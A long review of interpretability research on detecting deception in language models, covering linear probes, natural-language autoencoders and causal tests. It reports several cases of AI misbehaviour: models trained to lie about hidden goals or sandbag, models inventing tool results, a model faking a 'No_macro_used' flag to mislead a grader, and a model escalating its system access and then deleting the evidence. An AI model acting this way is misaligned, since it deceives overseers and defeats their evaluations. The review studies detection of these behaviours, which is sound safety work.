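Several later studies build on a linear probe from "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes", which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and describe its training. Each training pair contains the same factual statement under two system prompts, one that encourages honesty and one that encourages deception. The statement omits its last five words, and the probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. Because those tokens are the same under both prompts, the probe can't succeed by learning which words appear in lies. But it may learn to detect an instruction to deceive, since the prompts differ in their instructions.

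*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the original tests, which used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one test, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The researchers compared deceptive replies with transcripts unrelated to deception and with honest replies. The comparison with honest replies is stricter, because a probe that only detects talk of crime or cheating could still tell deceptive replies from unrelated transcripts.

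They set the probe's cut-off so that it should flag 1 per cent of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code calculated the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all replies. With a cut-off calculated from whole replies, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. The drop implies that the corrected cut-off is higher, so the original probably flagged more than 1 per cent of harmless replies.

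A label that mentions deception is even weaker evidence. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) had models play a game in which lying helped them win. Sparse autoencoder features automatically labelled as about deception rarely activated while the models lied, and steering with more than 100 such features didn't stop the lying. Perhaps these features respond to text about deception, such as crime fiction. Unlabelled features separated deceptive from compliant replies in the insider-trading scenario, so the activations may contain a usable signal that the labels miss. The paper describes these findings as preliminary.

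### Lies that a model learned in training

In most tests of deception probes, a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie. To test lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 model organisms that reason about a hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their replies. The behaviours include inventing citations, doing badly at maths in English, and assuming the user's gender.

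The researchers asked each model about its own hidden behaviour and about behaviours it didn't have. For example, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman might lie by denying that it knows her gender, but honestly deny knowing her hair colour. A detector that responds to denials in general would flag both. They kept a lie only if the chain of thought showed the relevant belief.

They compared three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Besides the Apollo probe, they tested a new probe that takes the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?". The third detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance:

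| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen trained lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But the cut-off calculated from Alpaca replies no longer fell between the two groups' scores, so the probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance and an auditor using that cut-off would have learned almost nothing.

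The Apollo probe also did poorly when the researchers prompted ordinary models to assume the user's gender and conceal it, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning.

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

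### The same denial, true and false

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported much better results on seven of the same model organisms. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

1. The conversation clearly establishes it, for instance in the result of a tool call.
2. The model says it when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say the opposite.
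3. The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

With the first kind of evidence, the transcript alone shows that the model knowingly said something false. Such cases are easy to collect, so the researchers used them, along with false statements about well-known facts, to assemble 163,016 training transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In many of them, the model gives a truthful or deceptive answer and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is honest after a truthful answer and a lie after a deceptive one, while "No" after a deceptive answer is an honest confession. A probe that responds to any mention of lying would wrongly flag the confession, so this design controls for text about deception. It doesn't control for instructed lying, which counts as a positive case in this dataset.

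At test time, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No". They subtract one score from the other to cancel out anything that raises both, such as a suspicious topic. Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens.

The most telling test uses two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, the text doesn't show which denial is the lie. The axial probe still separated the two groups of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cut-off set on the training distribution, it detected 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

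The eighth model organism makes it less likely that the probe succeeds merely by detecting a particular way in which fine-tuning changed one model. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, this model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. If the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, the same model, with the same weights, behaves normally. At a cut-off that flagged 2 per cent of honest denials, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users.

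The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden goal.

For each organism, the researchers compared the model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume the user's gender, and only 0.63 for the one that does badly at maths on purpose. The researchers argue that this last model may not represent its goal when someone only asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues found that such models reasoned about sandbagging on 94 per cent of new maths problems, which is consistent with this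 explanation because those models were given a problem to solve. But if researchers can explain any missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe otherwise, no result can count against the probe. They need evidence about the belief that doesn't depend on the probe, such as the effect of the added example.

A much simpler method did about as well on these organisms. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had classified differently. Much of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues' results may therefore come from asking the question and from this choice of cases.

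Two further tests use models that were not trained to lie for the experiment. In one, which resembles the planet question, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an answer key that pointed to another option. This rules out ignorance as the reason for a wrong answer, but a model may still switch to (C) because it believes the answer key, which would not be lying. The follow-up question is whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, so a high score may mean only that the probe detects the key's influence. The axial probe scored close to the maximum on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters, as did the models' own "Yes" and "No" probabilities.

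The other test used questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. On every model except the smallest, all the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by judging whether their text was false, so an uncensored model can do this task by reading them, and the labels don't show what the tested model believed. A probe would be most useful to someone who has access only to models with the same censorship.

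Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor simulated agents. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the harmful steps than monitors given only the agent's actions did.

### An invented result

A probe's score doesn't show what the falsehood is. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions from an NLA can show that a model has made something up. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, and made each one impossible by breaking a tool it required. They kept only cases where Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing value over 24 attempts and didn't tell the user.

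They averaged the activations over a window around the invented value, sampled 48 descriptions of the average, and had Claude Opus 4.8 rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each description indicated an invention. The judge was looking for phrases such as "mock license records" and "fake wallet audit results". A rating of 7 or more counted as a detection. On transcripts without an invention, about 1 per cent of descriptions reached that threshold.

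This low rate shows that the NLA doesn't label everything fake. A harder control would use the same broken tool with a model that admits the failure, to check whether the NLA detects the failed tool call or the invention. Another useful control would include invented values that the model takes to be real, because an honest error should not trigger the detector.

The scores varied greatly between NLAs trained identically except for the random seed. Bazzani and Mossing therefore decided against using this test to compare versions of the NLA. An auditor who trained a single NLA could also get an unusually good or bad one by luck. The word "mock" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model knows it has invented the record or that the whole task looks artificial to it.

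In a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the timing of a description helped show whether a model had planned to deceive. In the arithmetic problem with the rigged tool, the system prompt had told Claude Opus 4.6 to report tool results accurately, but the model gave its own answer. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the number, not at earlier ones. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. By tracing which internal features contributed to the answer, they also found that the model had relied more on its own earlier calculation than on the tool's result.

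### Three ways to change a suspicion

If a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test may be weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning didn't mention a test. The NLA's output for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

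Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested readings of this kind by changing the situation in three ways and predicting how the NLA's output would change:

| What the researchers changed | Predicted effect on signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts in place of real use | More |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer, depending on the direction |
| More realistic wording of the prompts | Fewer |

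The researchers measured suspicion in a transcript by sampling 50 random tokens from the model's responses and running the NLA on each. A language model then graded each of the NLA's descriptions, and one positive grade flagged the whole transcript. The grader's marks matched those of two researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions they marked by hand.

They first applied this measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) from Anthropic employees' coding sessions. Both were look-alikes, since the conversations were about designing evaluations but the model wasn't taking one.

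For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and its activations on a matched prompt that didn't. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded. On all six evaluations, the measure rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model had never mentioned a test.

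For the last experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations so that they looked more like real requests. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three predictions came true, but each experiment has an alternative explanation. Evaluations and real conversations contain different text, and so do the original and rewritten prompts. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of suspicion (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). An NLA that only described the format of the text could produce that phrase, and would stop producing it once the question looked like a lab message. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but it adds content about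 testing directly to the activations, and other experiments have already shown that verbalizers can report injected concepts. The three results are stronger evidence together than separately because no single alternative explanation covers them all.

Comparing the NLA with a reader that sees only the text, graded the same way, would show how much the NLA adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also discuss asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because a direct question may prompt the model to work out something it hadn't considered while responding, and because the model might not answer honestly.

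### Why the measure is only relative

On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA descriptions showed suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens and the suspicion appeared in only a small part of the text, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either.

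The choice of 50 tokens also affects the result, because each token adds a description that could get the transcript flagged. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flagged, the measure would flag about 10 per cent of transcripts with 10 tokens, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200, even though the model's state was the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. Calibrating the measure so that it did mean this would require cases where the model's level of suspicion was already known, and nobody has any.

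Comparing two readings is safer than interpreting one alone. If the measure drops from 30 to 10 per cent after a rewrite, with the same number of tokens and the same grader, the rewrite has probably made the evaluation less suspicious to the model, or at least less recognisable as a test. A single reading near zero is weaker evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test, because the blackmail evaluation shows that the NLA can miss a suspicion that is explicit in the model's output.

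### What developers have reported

Anthropic has included findings from NLAs in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce a case from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer code). It used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's output didn't mention a grader or misleading one.

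Bazzani and Mossing summarise another case from the same card. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless.

These cases come closer to deception in the full sense than most of the tests above, because the descriptions include a motive. But a person reading either transcript might well suggest the same motive, since a false variable and deleted evidence both look like concealment. The verbalizer could have inferred it too.

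According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Text inversion would not produce a mention of a grader from such a transcript. But the verbalizer might have learned that tasks of this kind usually have one. Researchers could check this by counting how often it mentions graders when it decodes similar requests from real users.

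## Does the model use what the decoder reads?

A decoder may correctly report that an activation encodes the expert's choice of (C), even though the model would have answered (C) without it. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the model's behaviour changes. Even then, the behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the expert.

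### Present, attributable, movable and used

For the planet question, the four steps that Eftekharizadeh distinguishes would look like this:

| The expert's choice is | What a researcher observes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe recovers the expert's letter from the activation | Attention copied the letter from the prompt, and nothing later uses it |
| Attributable | A few components carry most of the expert's effect on the output | Those components matter for any fluent answer |
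| Movable | Changing the activation changes the output | Almost any change at that place would do so |
| Causally used | Replacing the expert's (C) with (D) in the activation shifts the output towards (D), and a matched edit with no information about the letter does so much less | The edit may have changed something else along with the letter |

### Accurate probes that the model ignores

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* gives a simple case of information that is present but apparently unused. A hierarchical reasoning model is a network that solves puzzles by updating its activations repeatedly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could tell from the activations whether a Sudoku grid broke a rule or a path through a maze was valid. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the activation:

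$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat{w} \cdot h$ is the amount of the activation that lies along it. After the subtraction, that amount is zero, so the probe has nothing left to detect. On Sudoku and mazes, removing the probe's direction changed the network's behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions did. The network may hold the same information in other directions, so the test shows only that it didn't depend on the direction the probe found.

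Language models show the same pattern. Eftekharizadeh, Sudheendra and Srivastava reported in September 2026 that probes could tell almost perfectly whether an argument was logically valid, even where the model's answers were near chance. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had weak effects that were not specific compared with random directions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar result for Gemma, where a linear readout succeeded but steering failed.

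The case in Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, is less clear-cut than the title suggests. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements. An existing probe still distinguished the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how many answers changed:

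| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe's direction affects the model's behaviour, but its weights are a poor guide to which features are responsible. Removing the features closest to the probe changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but it changed fewer of the model's answers. This difference in changed answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that ranked highly only for the probe. Removing the shared features made the model answer "False" more often,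 but didn't make it honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statements were true.

A model can also use information without needing it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, had GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Before any features were removed, the correct name scored on average 3.73 logits higher than the wrong one (logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Removing a feature that responded to a particular name cut this gap by about 0.7, so the feature contributed. But when Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still preferred the correct name on 98 per cent of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have the weakest effects.

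Decoders can also miss information that affects behaviour. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf on function vectors, which represent a task a model has inferred from examples. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding such a vector steered the output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a small neural probe all failed to decode the answer.

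### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

With an NLA, a researcher can test an explanation by editing its words, because the reconstructor turns text back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The test had five steps:

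1. Take the explanation $z$ of the activation at the line break.
2. Change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", which gives an edited explanation $z'$.
3. Rebuild an activation from each text and subtract one from the other: $\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$.
4. Add this difference to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break only, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

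$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

5. Let the model write the second line.

The subtraction matters because the reconstruction is imperfect, and errors that both versions share cancel out.

Steering succeeded about half the time. In one example, it changed the ending from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, but some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

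The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", with or without a plan. The new endings also don't rhyme with "grab it". If the steering had replaced one planned rhyme with another, one would expect them to, as when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" after a line ending in "night". *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that stronger causal accounts of planning require an effect both on the target word and on the words that prepare for it. It also cites evidence that the effects of changing a future rhyme vary with the model and the position of the edit.

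Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a difference themselves. They replaced the entire activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it made Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently produce "mouse". The NLA for Haiku was trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

### From "reward" to "penalty"

Their other edit doesn't contain the expected answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with and without a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did mention that even numbers earned a reward.

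The researchers chose the character that closes the formula in the prompt, where the activation strongly encoded the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of that activation, rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and averaged the differences. They added this average at that token only and sampled an answer. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and all its answers were numbers.

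This is stronger evidence than the couplet because a vector that only promoted the word "penalty" would not obviously produce odd numbers. The model had to combine the changed information about the reward with the choice it faced. Steering with a random vector increased the share of odd answers less, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance at that token would have stopped the model from giving even numbers.

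The random vector doesn't rule out the possibility that the edit merely weakened the information about the reward. Because the model gives odd numbers by default, that alone could increase their share. One could test this by changing "reward" to an unrelated word, such as "recipe", and steering with that difference. If this produced just as many odd answers, the effect would not be specific to "penalty".

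The set-up is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, such as the size of the reward, greatly altered how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers. The experiment also appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public API, which outside developers use to access the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think sampling settings may matter, and they describe the experiment as a toy setting.

### Checking the calculator case without the NLA

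Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check whether Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before the rigged tool returned 492. This method uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output, so it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's text.

The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while the model read the original problem, and one for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The first outweighed the second when the model wrote its answer. If the early calculation described by the NLA were made up, its agreement with this separate method would be a coincidence.

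But gradients only estimate an effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features ranked highest by gradient alone, only 5.4 per cent of answers changed. A more direct test of the explanation would be to suppress the feature for 91 and see whether the model then answers 492.

### Three kinds of evidence about an expert's hint

In a September 2026 study, Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model that explains an answer after giving it draws on what caused the answer. He took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where (X) was always a wrong option.

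Over 2,116 questions, three models chose the expert's option about 22 per cent of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it, so the expert was a cause of many answers. But in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4 per cent did. These omissions don't settle the question, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence in the activations.

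He gave each model the question, told it that it had answered (X), and asked why. For comparison, he used the same prompt with the expert choosing a different wrong option. The stated answer stayed the same, so only the explanation could change. He then tried three kinds of test, each with a matched null, which is a control built the same way but without the identity of the expert's choice.

One test was whether a few components carried most of the expert's effect on the explanation. The control was a random set of components of the same type from the same layers. On one group of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random set. On an independent group, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.

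Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the model's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale, compared with 0.189 when the copied activations came from a run in which the expert had chosen another option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had chosen.

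For the main test, he estimated the direction in which an activation moves when the expert switches from one option to another. On held-out questions, these directions explained between 94 and 97 per cent of the variance in these shifts, depending on the model (this share, called $R^2$, works like the FVE of an NLA). At the last token before the answer, he then removed the activation's component along the direction. He measured the effect as how far the explanation's next-token probabilities moved towards those for the expert's other choice, where 1 means as far as changing the expert's sentence would move them.

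This test had two nulls. One was a random direction with the same typical pattern of variation as the real activations. The other came from repeating the whole fitting procedure after scrambling the option labels separately for each training question, so that they no longer showed which option the expert had chosen.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction had an $R^2$ of 0.95 and produced the largest effect in the study, clearly larger than that of the random direction in all three repetitions. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of this effect. The effect was also small, at 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the expert's sentence.

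### Subtracting the matched null

Eftekharizadeh counts only the part of the effect that exceeds the null:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention meant to act on the expert's choice, $I_0$ is the matched null, and $\Delta$ is an intervention's effect. Suppose (with invented numbers) that removing the expert's direction moves the explanation 10 per cent of the way towards the other choice, removing a random direction moves it 1 per cent, and removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels moves it 7 per cent. The test looks successful if the null is the random direction, because the specificity is 9 percentage points, but the specificity is only 3 points if the null is the scrambled-label direction, which produces 70 per cent of the effect even though it was fitted without the correct labels.

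Eftekharizadeh required the upper end of this share's 95 per cent confidence interval to be below 50 per cent. The effect also had to be distinguishable from zero, and the null's effect had to be between −0.1 and 0.1.

The scrambled null may be too strict. It combines real differences between expert choices under the wrong labels, so removing it may also remove some information about the expert. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling changes which pairs of options the fit compares, and describes the null as a stress test that doesn't isolate the expert's choice perfectly. It still revealed a problem that the random direction did not reveal.

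### One qualified pass

The two Qwen3 models also failed the main test. The smaller one showed no detectable effect. In the larger one, replacing the expert's choice in the activation had about 0.01 per cent of the effect of changing the sentence.

Eftekharizadeh later ran the test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which met all the criteria when he replaced the component for the expert's choice with the component for the other choice. The effect was 0.047 per cent of the natural effect. But the edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled-direction edit and twelve times as large as the random-direction edit, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever it represents. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and did not change the criteria afterwards.

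There is another possible explanation. When the expert's choice changes but the stated answer stays at (X), the expert no longer agrees with the answer, so the test can't distinguish information about which option the expert chose from information about whether the expert agrees.

This model also shows that decodability can be only loosely related to influence. The expert's sentence raised the rate of choosing the expert's option by 29.7 points in Llama-3.2-1B, less than half as much as in Llama-3.2-3B, yet $R^2$ was almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.95.

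### Why failure means "not established"

A model may use the expert when it explains its answer even if a test fails to show it. Eftekharizadeh's main test changed one direction at one token in one layer. The explanation might depend on other directions, on several tokens together, or on an encoding that no single direction captures. The expert's sentence also stays in the prompt, so attention can carry it to the explanation by a route the edit doesn't affect. He therefore concludes only that causal use is "not established" for the pathways he tested.

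Some failed interventions don't support even that conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a steering experiment with a check specified in advance. The researchers steered the activation at the answer position, where an effective method should have changed the answer, but none of the 400 answers changed. They classified the experiment as uninterpretable, because a method that fails where it should work can't show that a variable has no effect elsewhere.

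### Rules for a fair test

Researchers have many choices to make in an intervention experiment, and trying enough of them can produce a favourable result by luck. Eftekharizadeh's protocol limits this in four ways:

1. **Choose the site before seeing any outcomes.** He chose the layer by how well he could recover the expert's choice there, using separate development questions. Choosing the layer where the intervention worked best would have biased the test. The drawback is that this rule favours layers where the expert's letter is encoded most literally, such as layers 2 and 3, which may not be where the model uses it.
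2. **Freeze the method.** He revised his methods during development, and dropped a version that tried to represent every expert choice with a single direction. After that, he fixed the nulls, thresholds and measures. If researchers replace each method that fails on the test data, the one that finally succeeds is weak evidence.
3. **Use the test set once.** On an earlier set of questions, removing the expert's direction from Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test set, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.
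4. **Measure the size of each edit.** Two directions of length 1 can still produce very different edits. If an activation has a component of 5 along one direction and 1 along another, removing the first is an edit five times as large. The comparison with scrambled labels on Llama-3.2-3B passed this check, since the two edits were of similar size.

At the edit strength Eftekharizadeh used, nearly all the written explanations stayed exactly the same, and the small effects appeared only in the next-token probabilities. He also refused to increase the strength just to make the explanations change, because that would have been another search for a favourable result.

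### Rebuilding activations without reproducing behaviour

NLA training rewards accurate reconstruction of an activation, on the assumption that a close copy preserves what matters. Im, Oldfield and colleagues found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) that better reconstruction can coincide with worse recovery of behaviour.

The researchers gave Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accounts of ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer of each account was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user also suggested that the writer was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent and Gemma's from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent. In 500 responses to such prompts, the researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in 113 from DeepSeek and only 4 from Gemma.

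To find out where the suggestion acted, they ran the same written response through the model after each version of the prompt and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They then trained a small network to edit the activations in a middle layer so that one version of the prompt would produce the other's results. One version of this network learned to match the output probabilities, and another learned to rebuild the activations. They scored both by

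$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average difference between the two sets of output probabilities without any edit, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference that remains after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit reproduces the other prompt's effect perfectly, and a negative score means that it makes the match worse.

On the DeepSeek model, the network trained to match outputs recovered 47.8 per cent of the difference, while the one trained to rebuild activations recovered 20.4 per cent. On Gemma, the second network's recovery could be negative. Yet this network rebuilt the activations more accurately on both models. A likely reason is that the reconstruction error weights every direction equally, whereas the later layers may respond strongly to a few directions and hardly at all to others.

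The comparison somewhat favours the network trained on outputs, because it could edit the whole prompt and response, while the other edited only the final question and the response. Neither network was an NLA, so the gap may be a different size for NLAs. Still, an NLA could have a high FVE and lose the small part of the activation that affects the answer.

The network trained on outputs could also have found an edit that works but differs from anything the model normally does. Im and colleagues therefore used it only to choose which tokens to examine. Many of the important edits were at the final question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation. They then copied the model's own activations at those tokens from one version of the prompt to the other, which recovered 16.2 per cent of the difference on Gemma and 19.3 per cent on DeepSeek. Across their tests, copying activations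 at the chosen tokens recovered roughly 2 to 8 times as much as copying them at the same number of random tokens. Part of the suggestion's effect therefore passes through tokens that a person reading the transcript would probably skip, though most of the effect remains unexplained.

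## Do decoded readings predict behaviour better than the transcript?

A transcript often shows why a model did something, so a decoder is useful only if it adds to what a careful reader could work out from the text. One way to measure this is to compare the same predictor's forecasts with and without a decoder. *Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, made this comparison while studying whether explanations help predict the effects of prompt edits. None of the three decoders tested improved the forecasts.

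### Forecasting the effect of an edit

The researchers wanted behaviours whose causes nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses from the target model to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt, and wrote a yes/no question to detect it. It then tried roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the yes/no question for every response, to measure how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit.

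In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's response gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. After the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 did. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. The claim that renaming the parameters affects the error rate therefore counts as true, and the claim that removing the rest of the script affects it counts as false.

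Each investigation supplied up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are plausible because the investigator had selected them as worth testing. The model that described the edits wasn't shown their results, so its wording couldn't reveal them. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague mechanisms, effects that didn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 true and 612 false. The labels come from running the edits, so they don't depend on whether Opus 4.6 explained the behaviour correctly.

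### Three decoders and no gain

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the edit would shift the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. In the other conditions, it could also call one decoder up to five times. An activation oracle answered a question about any stretch of the transcript. An NLA described up to 32 tokens per call. A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a short description of each.

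The predictor could only read activations. The correct answer is the result of editing the prompt, so a predictor that could make the edit would see the answer directly, and one that could steer the model might get close to it. The study therefore doesn't test decoders together with the interventions researchers use to check whether a model relies on a cue.

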